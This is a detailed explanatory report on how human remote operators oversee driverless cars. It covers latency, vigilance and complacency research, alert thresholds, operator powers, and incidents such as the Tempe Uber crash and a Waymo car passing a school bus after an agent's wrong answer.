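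The review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* criticises the idea that a remote operator can easily replace a standby driver in the vehicle. It describes remote operation as a fundamentally different task, in which the operator has poorer situation awareness, more mental work and less capacity to intervene in time. It also notes that some commercial proposals would have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. The criticism applies most strongly when the remote operator must catch the software's mistakes, as a safety driver would, and less when the car has already stopped and only needs an answer.

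### The latencies that companies disclosed

*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator, in one direction unless stated otherwise. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies for their average and worst-case latency. The table combines their letters with the follow-up answers given in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
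| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad (medians) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Half of all transmissions are slower than the median, and nobody outside Waymo knows by how much. The companies may also have measured different things. Waymo defines its latency as the time needed to send information between the agent and the car. It is unclear whether that includes capturing, compressing and displaying the video. If it does not, the picture can be considerably older than the network delay suggests.

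The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey and Waymo disagree about how much the distance to the Philippines matters. McNamara argues that distance matters much less than the route through the network, since Waymo's two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart yet have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the 100 ms gap between domestic and overseas staff undermines this argument. Both have a point. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 60 ms to cross the roughly 12,000 km between the Philippines and the western United States. Distance therefore accounts for much of the gap, but adds little to a reply that takes seconds.

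Markey's office also cites *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* (Neumeier et al., 2019), which suggests that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That figure applies to a person who steers and brakes from a distance, and the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

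For remote assistance, the companies' main defence is that the car checks every answer against what its sensors currently detect. Zoox writes that its robotaxis would not act on guidance from stale video if it conflicted with reality. This protects well against things the software can detect, but less well when the agent's answer concerns something the software could not interpret, because the software then has little to check the answer against. Markey's office doubts the defence because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, although investigators have not attributed that mistake to latency.

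Tesla's silence is harder to excuse because its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. The research on remote driving is therefore more relevant to Tesla than to the other six companies. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 ms.

### Jitter, dropouts and compressed video

Latency varies from moment to moment, which engineers call *jitter*. A remote driver can learn to allow for a steady delay by steering a little early, but with jitter they don't know how early to steer. The receiving computer can smooth out jitter by holding back the frames that arrive quickly, but this makes every frame as late as the slow ones. Nuro says its system adapts to network conditions, reduces this buffering, and keeps the total delay to a few hundred milliseconds.

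During a dropout, the data stop altogether. A frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one, so the display has to make the age of the image obvious. Amador and colleagues describe one way to make dropouts rarer. Designated Driver, a company that sells remote operation, uses a module that can connect to as many as eight mobile operators at once. In a 2019 press release, the company reported latencies below 100 ms over 4G.

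High-resolution video normally needs at least 4 to 10 megabits per second, according to Lu, Zhong and Shi in *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, and a moving vehicle cannot count on getting that from a mobile network. When the connection weakens, the software compresses the video more heavily, and the operator first loses fine detail, such as the word on a temporary sign, the colour of a distant traffic light or the movement of an officer's hand. *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes a method that protects important parts of the picture, such as signs and lights, and compresses the rest. The method depends on the system choosing the right parts to protect, and it may well miss a hazard that the software has failed to recognise.

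### Remote driving under delay

Delay causes so much trouble in remote driving because the driver is constantly correcting the car's course. They see the car drift left and steer right, but the delayed video still shows it drifting, so they steer further. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, they have turned too far and have to steer back.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) measured how delay affects people driving a small mobile robot. The statistics correspond to ten participants, who each drove under several delays of up to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy first both fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Between 400 and 500 ms, participants did not slow down significantly further, although their accuracy generally worsened as the delay grew. The paper interprets this as evidence that people stop compensating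 at about 400 ms, but with only ten participants, the study could have missed a small further slowdown.

*Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* cites a maximum of 170 ms for the entire loop from the car's camera to the operator and back to the car's controls. This limit is impossible to meet because it includes the operator's response time, and people need about 200 ms just to press a button when a light flashes. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), by contrast, reports a simulator experiment on remote operation and latency in which the researchers judged the participants' performance "good enough" but still called for studies in real traffic.

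The vehicle can add more delay than the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the movement of a real car over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was usually low but reached 750 ms, and the paper attributes the steering response largely to the car's control system and steering mechanism. A faster mobile network would do little to shorten that part of the delay. The paper concludes that the system is safe at speeds below 20 km/h.

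These limits look less contradictory when converted to distances. At 20 km/h a car moves about 4 metres in 750 ms, and on a freeway at 29 metres per second it moves about 5 metres in 170 ms. A latency limit therefore means little without a speed. A slow car can also stop within a few metres if the picture freezes.

### A closure 150 metres ahead

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 29 metres per second (65 mph) when the cones of a freeway closure come into view 150 metres ahead. At that speed, it will reach them in 5.2 seconds. The table gives invented but plausible times for a fairly quick request for help.

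| Step | Time taken | Total so far | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software recognises that it needs help | 1 s | 1 s | 29 m |
| An agent becomes free and opens the request | 2 s | 3 s | 87 m |
| Video reaches the agent | 0.15 s | 3.15 s | 91 m |
| The agent understands the scene | 5 s | 8.15 s | 236 m |
| The agent decides | 1 s | 9.15 s | 265 m |
| The answer reaches the car | 0.15 s | 9.3 s | 270 m |

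The car passes the first cones while the agent is still working out what the video shows. The answer arrives after 9.3 seconds, when the car is 120 metres inside the closure.

The agent has less than 5.2 seconds, because the car also needs room to stop. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes 60 metres from this speed, so the car would have to start braking within 3.1 seconds. After 3.1 seconds, the agent has not yet received a picture. The table also assumes that the car responds instantly to the agent's answer.

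A perfect network would cut the total to 9 seconds, which is still far too long. Moving the agent from Michigan to the Philippines would add 0.2 seconds. For requests like this one, a company gains much more by shortening the wait or by having the software show clearly what it can't interpret. But even if the agent had been free at once and had understood the scene in 2 seconds, the answer would have taken 4.3 seconds, which is too late for the car to stop.

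Detecting the closure earlier helps more. With the same 9.3-second chain, the car would need to detect it about 330 metres away to get an answer and brake hard, or about 410 metres away to brake gently at 3 metres per second squared. Driving more slowly also works. With 150 metres available and gentle braking, the chain is just quick enough at 13 metres per second, or about 29 mph.

The car can also create time by braking. If it starts to brake as soon as it recognises the problem, one second after the cones come into view, and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it stops 16 metres short of the closure. The agent can then take 9.3 seconds to answer. The remaining danger comes from the traffic behind, since the car is now stopped in or near a fast lane. In a quiet side street, the same sequence would delay its passengers by only a few seconds.

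### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo car that struck a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026 had no time to request remote help. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving north at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went forward and ran into the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The car braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. She walked to the curb with minor injuries.

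Waymo's agents do not watch cars live. If one had been watching this car, and the video took 0.15 seconds to arrive, the agent took one second to react and the command took another 0.15 seconds to reach the car, the car would have travelled almost 10 metres before it began to brake. The car's own braking before contact probably lasted about 0.7 seconds, so the agent's command would have arrived after the collision.

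Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach remote staff in about 100 ms, and its cars to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. In this case the car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb farther up the street, where it stayed until the police arrived. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds makes no difference to a call for an ambulance. Before moving the car, the agent had to be sure that the girl and anyone helping her were out of its way, with only a screen to judge by, but there was time to look carefully because the car had already stopped.

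## Who notices the problem: a person watching or a vehicle that calls for help

A company can have a person watch each vehicle and step in when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does, or it can have a person respond only when the vehicle's software requests help. Someone watching can catch mistakes that never trigger a request, such as driving past cones into a closed lane, but only while paying attention. Someone who only answers requests doesn't have to keep watching the road when nothing is happening.

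Robotaxi companies, including Waymo, mostly rely on requests for help. Tesla writes in its letter to Markey that its remote staff watch a queue of requests, which can come from the car or a rider, and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. Zoox writes that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help.

### Why watchers stop noticing

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test to find out and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second, and twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double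 jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or slightly more in each later one, a decline in detection that psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

Later research found that some of the decrement occurs because people learn how rare the signal is and start to want more evidence before they respond. Watching is also tiring, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in their 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

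Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had no machine to rely on, a safety driver watches one that is nearly always right. People tend to check such a machine less than they should, which researchers call *automation complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system handled engine faults, and to catch any faults the system missed. People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about four-fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all of them.

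Complacency therefore depends heavily on what else competes for the watcher's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who was alone in the car. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), for which investigators compared the car's data with video of the driver.

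| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her about 107 metres ahead and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
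| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, detected an emergency and began a one-second pause before any braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continued the pause | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
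| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

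Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During the pause, the safety driver was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked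 perfectly.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road about 23 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The safety drivers in Favarò and colleagues' study took about three seconds or less on average, so an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash.

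The NTSB calls the safety driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", though it also says she distracted herself deliberately by streaming television. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had also caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Phone use was probably more common than that, because Uber seldom checked the video and usually did so only after someone reported a violation.

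About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the same driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This was only one alert, and perhaps an easy one, but it shows that she could respond to an alert even when she was watching poorly. The emergency alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Even an attentive person can fail to stop a machine's mistake if they have little time and no independent way to check it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, though according to the U.S. Army nobody was hurt.

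The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether an approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, and the system sends coded signals that prompt aircraft to identify themselves, according to MIT Technology Review. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, which should have replied to those signals. It found that the crew had followed procedures and fired in perceived self-defence, Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* reported.

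Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers the signal, so the missing reply gave the crew no reason to doubt the computer. If the threat had been real, waiting could have killed them. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in its 2004 inquiry that the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire.

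The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The Board wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Without better identification and combined sensor data, giving the operators a greater role would have done little good, because they would still have been judging the same icons.

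Patriots appear to have intercepted nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very small rate of misidentification could lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

A remote agent who approves a car's proposed path is in a similar position if the screen shows only the software's reconstruction of the scene. If the software has missed a cyclist, the reconstruction omits the cyclist too. Camera video lets the agent check the reconstruction.

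### What makes a vehicle ask for help

A car needs rules for when to ask for help. One common approach is to ask when the software has low confidence in its interpretation, such as when it assigns a 55% probability to traffic cones closing the left lane and 45% to their closing the right. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, and software can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer.

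A vehicle can also request help when its components disagree, for example when the camera data indicate a pedestrian and the lidar data indicate a parked bicycle, or when its interpretation keeps changing. In Tempe, the software had changed its classification of Herzberg twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. A rule that treated unstable classifications as a warning could have triggered a request then. A remote agent would have been too slow to help, but the car could have started to slow down.

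A third kind of rule checks for progress. If a car has stood still for a minute with a green light ahead, something is probably wrong even if the software can't identify it. This rule catches many odd situations, but only after the car has stopped, so it misses a car driving smoothly through a road closure.

Cars can also call for help before they leave the conditions or behaviour their developers have approved. Uber's test car alerted its driver before it reached the edge of its mapped area. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a choice outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, remote staff can approve it. A map boundary is easy to detect, but a temporary closure that isn't on the map may not be.

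Each rule has a threshold, and companies set it differently. Waymo told Markey that its cars may ask about an ambiguous situation even when they can confidently proceed. That suggests a low threshold, which is reasonable when a request takes a few seconds of an agent's time and the car keeps driving. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a very low speed when they ask, so each unnecessary request is more likely to delay passengers and traffic.

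Request counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that companies hide how often their staff help because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reports. But a cautious company may have a high count because its cars request help early. A company could also cut its count overnight by raising the threshold for requesting help, without improving how its cars drive.

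### False alarms when emergencies are rare

Suppose a fleet drives 30,000 hours a day, or 1.8 million vehicle-minutes, and ten of those minutes contain an emergency that a remote operator could help with. The software scores every minute for signs of trouble and alerts an operator if the score passes a threshold. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught per day | Emergencies missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
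| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low: false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary minutes | 9 | 1 | 1,800 | 1 in 201 |
| Medium: 0.01% | 7 | 3 | 180 | 1 in 27 |
| High: 0.001% | 4 | 6 | 18 | 1 in 5.5 |

At the low threshold, the software raises no alert in 99.9% of ordinary minutes, but 200 of every 201 alerts are still false because ordinary minutes vastly outnumber emergencies. Agents can trust alerts much more at the high threshold, but the software misses more than 2,000 emergencies a year.

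If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, the low threshold needs about 15 hours of staff time a day, which a company of this size could easily provide. The effect on the agents' judgement may be worse. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. An agent who has dismissed 200 false alarms may also dismiss a real alert.

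Using different thresholds for different responses can soften the trade-off. A false request for help wastes half a minute, while hard braking for nothing at 45 mph can cause a rear-end collision. The car can therefore ask for help on weak evidence, slow gently on somewhat stronger evidence, and brake hard only when a collision is likely. Uber had good reason to worry about false braking, but it responded by delaying the brakes without alerting the driver.

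### Which countermeasures work

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash. It resumed with a camera system that sounds a chime when the safety driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The crashed car also had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. A live system would very probably have sounded during the driver's 26.5-second glance away from the road, long before the crash. Such a system can't detect whether a driver facing the road is paying attention, so it works much better against phone use than against the vigilance decrement.

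The company also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a mandatory break after two. These limits make sense for fatigue, but they would not have affected the Tempe trip, because the driver had been on public roads for 39 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. To follow that schedule, a company would need to rotate its watchers far more often than Uber did.

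Limits for remote staff vary widely. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Interiano writes that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with lunch and other breaks. Answering requests is less monotonous than watching a road, so Mackworth's half-hour doesn't apply directly, but a quiet night shift with few requests is closer to the conditions he tested.

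Uber had two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it moved the second person's note-taking to a tablet and left the driver alone. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber went back to two after the Tempe crash. The NTSB considers the second person an extra pair of eyes and a reminder of the driver's duties. A colleague in the car would probably have kept the Tempe driver from streaming a show. The evidence that a second person prevents subtler lapses is weaker. Two people who trust the same machine can make the same mistake, and in flight-simulator experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), two-person crews were no better than single pilots at catching the automation's errors.

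Managers can also insert test events so that people encounter what they are watching for more often. Airport security software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was fictional. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in the laboratory that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare targets afterwards. An operations centre could add recorded emergencies to the queue fairly easily, as long as the tests never delayed a real request. Testing a safety driver this way is much harder, because staging a dangerous software failure on a public road would itself be dangerous.

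The best-supported countermeasure for a crash like the one in Tempe is a second automated monitor. Besides Volvo's simulations, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber later solved the problems that had led it to disable Volvo's system by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so both could run together.

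A second monitor helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two monitors with independent errors both use the low threshold from the table. If the car alerts an agent only when both detect trouble, they produce about two false alarms a day instead of 1,800 and still catch about eight of the ten emergencies. If an alert from either is enough, they miss only one emergency every ten days but produce about 3,600 false alarms a day. Monitors that share cameras and training data will often fail together, which makes the benefit much smaller.

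### Tesla's monitors and following cars

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. The employee sees the road well and can react to mistakes the software misses, but has no brake pedal. That September, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that included highways.

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the robotaxis were driving "with no safety monitor in the car". Futurism, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla appeared to have put its monitors in cars that followed the robotaxis for the whole trip, so Musk's statement could be literally true while a person was still watching. In March 2026, Tesla told Markey about remote staff who answer requests and software that detects when those staff are inattentive, but did not mention following cars. On that evidence, Tesla's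 oversight in early 2026 combined answering requests with at least some continuous watching.

A person in a following car is less able to prevent a crash than a safety driver. The robotaxi blocks part of their view of the road ahead, and they can stop it only with a remote control that works quickly enough. If they are alone, they also have to drive their own car, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people miss automation failures when they have other tasks. A follower can still notice that a robotaxi has entered a closed lane or stopped in a dangerous place, and reach a stranded passenger within a minute. But following every robotaxi takes a second car and at least one employee per trip, which removes most of the savings from having no driver.

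## What the remote operator is allowed to do

The company decides how a remote operator can respond to a request. Some operators can only answer the vehicle's questions, while others can take over its steering and brakes. Even an operator who can't steer can cause a dangerous manoeuvre by giving a wrong answer that the car acts on.

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts published designs by the part of the driving software that the operator replaces or corrects. It divides that software into three simplified stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path and speed, and carrying out the plan with the steering and brakes. An operator who takes over more stages generally needs a faster connection, and less of the vehicle's software remains to catch the operator's mistakes.

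### From answering a question to taking the wheel

The table combines designs from the survey with powers that companies have described, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The delays are estimates.

| Power | Who steers and brakes | Delay it tolerates | What a human error can cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a question | The vehicle | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely | The vehicle acts on a false belief, such as that a closed lane is open |
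| Correcting what the vehicle has detected | The vehicle | Seconds to minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely | The vehicle drives into something the operator marked as harmless |
| Approving a proposed manoeuvre | The vehicle | A few seconds, if the vehicle checks again before moving | An illegal or badly timed manoeuvre |
| Drawing a path | The vehicle, which may depart from the path | A few seconds | A route into a closed road or an oncoming lane |
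| Moving the vehicle at walking pace | The vehicle, on the operator's command | Up to about a second | A bump, or a slow move into the path of traffic |
| Full remote driving | The operator | A few tenths of a second, and less at higher speeds | Any crash that a driver can cause |
| Ordering a stop | The vehicle | Depends on how close the danger is | A stop in a fast lane or on a railway crossing |

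Letting the operator correct what the vehicle has detected can be riskier than it looks. For example, a car might stop for a cloud of steam that its software has classed as an obstacle. In a design by Feiler and Diermeyer that the survey describes, the operator sees the detected objects in a 3D view with the video laid over it, outlines the steam and marks the area as free space. The car then drives on by itself. If a person is standing in the steam, the operator has removed them from the data the car uses to avoid collisions. A badly drawn path is often less dangerous, because the car still checks it for obstacles.

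Operators can approve manoeuvres in several ways. In *interactive path planning*, the software computes many possible paths, groups similar ones together and offers the operator the best of each group. The operator can choose only from these, which excludes paths the software classes as undrivable but also any good path it failed to find. In *waypoint guidance*, the operator clicks points on a camera image or a map, and the vehicle plans its own way along them. Majstorović and colleagues note that this method tolerates network delay well but can lead to slow, stop-and-go driving.

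The survey counts *trajectory guidance* as remote driving, although the operator does not steer directly. The operator sets the path and speed, and the vehicle follows them without planning anything itself. In one version, the operator supplies a few metres of path at a time, and the vehicle stops at the end of each piece unless another has arrived, so it stops within a few metres if the connection drops.

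In *direct control*, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals, and the vehicle does what they command. *Shared control* uses the same controls, but the vehicle's software can override a command that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. The override protects against operator mistakes only if the software still detects obstacles correctly, so it helps least when the vehicle requested help because its perception had failed. Researchers had tested four of the survey's six shared-control systems only in simulation.

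Ordering a stop is hard to place on this scale because it takes less skill than drawing a path but overrides whatever the vehicle was doing. The survey classes it as remote monitoring, since it can prevent harm but can't help a stuck vehicle continue. It is also little use to an operator who connects only after the vehicle has stopped and signaled for help.

### What companies permit

Aurora and May Mobility let remote staff advise their vehicles but not drive them. Interiano writes that Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody, including staff and hackers, can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator. This gives Aurora a security advantage over companies that build in remote driving and then have to protect it, although an intruder who could respond to a truck's requests for guidance might still misdirect it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay suggestions from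 its staff.

Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say that their staff do not drive. A Motional agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. At an emergency scene, the agent can also direct the car to move or to stop safely while someone assesses the situation.

Waymo's agents handle tasks such as checking whether a passenger has left the car and suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the system sends each request only to an agent certified to handle it. Agents can also go beyond advice by using a tool to prompt a stopped car to move out of a high-speed lane, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. At that speed a car covers about 0.9 metres a second, so crossing a lane would probably take more than ten seconds. The low speed makes video delay less dangerous but keeps the car in the lane longer.

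Tesla gives its operators the widest powers of the seven companies that answered Markey. According to Tesla's letter, they can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination, lock or unlock its doors and reboot its systems. Some powers that don't involve steering can still be dangerous, since unlocking a door at the wrong moment could let a passenger step into traffic. Tesla says its software checks the connection and the car's condition before an operator can drive the car directly, then limits acceleration and caps the speed at 10 mph.

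Tesla argues that direct control lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. This is a good argument when the car is blocking a fire engine and its software cannot find a way out. A company whose remote operators can only advise the car has to send someone, which may take many minutes.

The German company Vay uses remote driving routinely. Its remote drivers deliver rental cars to customers in Las Vegas, who drive the cars themselves and then hand them back to a remote driver. The remote drivers therefore practise throughout their working day. Tesla says its operators take control only in rare cases, so Bainbridge's warning about unpractised skills applies to them.

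### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla redacted the narratives in its crash reports to NHTSA until May 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces 17 of these narratives. A remote operator was driving in two of the crashes.

In July 2025, a Tesla stopped on the right side of a street in Austin and did not move forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for support. The remote operator took control, turned left towards the opposite side of the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The narrative Alvarez gives does not mention an injury, but Electrek reports one that did not require hospitalization.

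In January 2026, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left fender and tyre. In NHTSA's data, the driver type for this crash is "None", so a search of that field for remote drivers would miss it.

Neither car had passengers. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, both had a safety monitor behind the wheel. In July 2025, however, Tesla's monitors in Austin generally sat in the front passenger seat, where they had no brake pedal.

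A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. The car went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while the operator was still recovering it. This was the first crash for which Tesla listed the driver as remote.

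Successful remote interventions don't produce crash reports, which is why every intervention in those reports ended in a collision, as Electrek comments. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive remotely, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Three crashes by the end of May 2026 would mean a failure rate of 1% if operators had driven 300 times by then, and 0.01% if they had driven 30,000 times.

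All three crashes happened below 10 mph, the maximum Tesla now gives, and the damage was minor, but the low speed did not prevent the collisions. A car braking hard from 9 mph needs little more than a metre to stop, so software that detected the fence and the barricade could have stopped the car in time if Tesla had allowed it to overrule the operator. The safeguards in Tesla's letter do not include such an override. However, an override could leave a car stuck at a barricade by preventing the operator from moving it.

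### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo agent sent a car past a stopped school bus, even though the agent could not control the car's steering or brakes (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin and stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no divider and a 35 mph speed limit. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals.

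An empty Waymo approaching the school bus from the opposite direction, in the left eastbound through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

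The car was right to stop, and staying there until the bus withdrew its stop arms would have been safe and legal. The agent's answer led it to make an illegal manoeuvre instead, so in this case the request for help made the outcome worse.

The agent's reason for answering "No" is not publicly known. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which may have made it look as if the bus was not holding up traffic, or the signals may have been hard to see on the screen. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow. The agent probably had one, since they worked in Michigan and Waymo's exception for foreign licences concerns its staff in the Philippines. A short delay would not explain the answer, because the stop arms were out before and after the agent gave it.

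Waymo had already changed its software after earlier cases of this kind. In its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA, it explained that a car yielding to a school bus could move off because the software determined that the car was in the bus's way. By 17 November 2025, the company had updated all affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The update does not help if an agent has told the car that the bus's signals are off.

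The NTSB's preliminary account, published on 3 March 2026, does not give a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so final findings may come in early 2027. NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine what caused the incidents that followed the software update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It may therefore show whether wrong answers from agents contributed to other cases. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

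Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the Austin school district had recorded more than 10,000 school bus violations by human drivers in a year, against at least two dozen by Waymo's cars at the time. There are far more human drivers, so the totals are weak evidence of who is safer. The comparison also leaves out the remote operator's role in this case. The Waymo passed the bus after requesting a remote operator's judgement, which was supposed to be better than its own, whereas the five human drivers who passed it had relied on their own judgement.

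### Will the vehicle reject unsafe advice?

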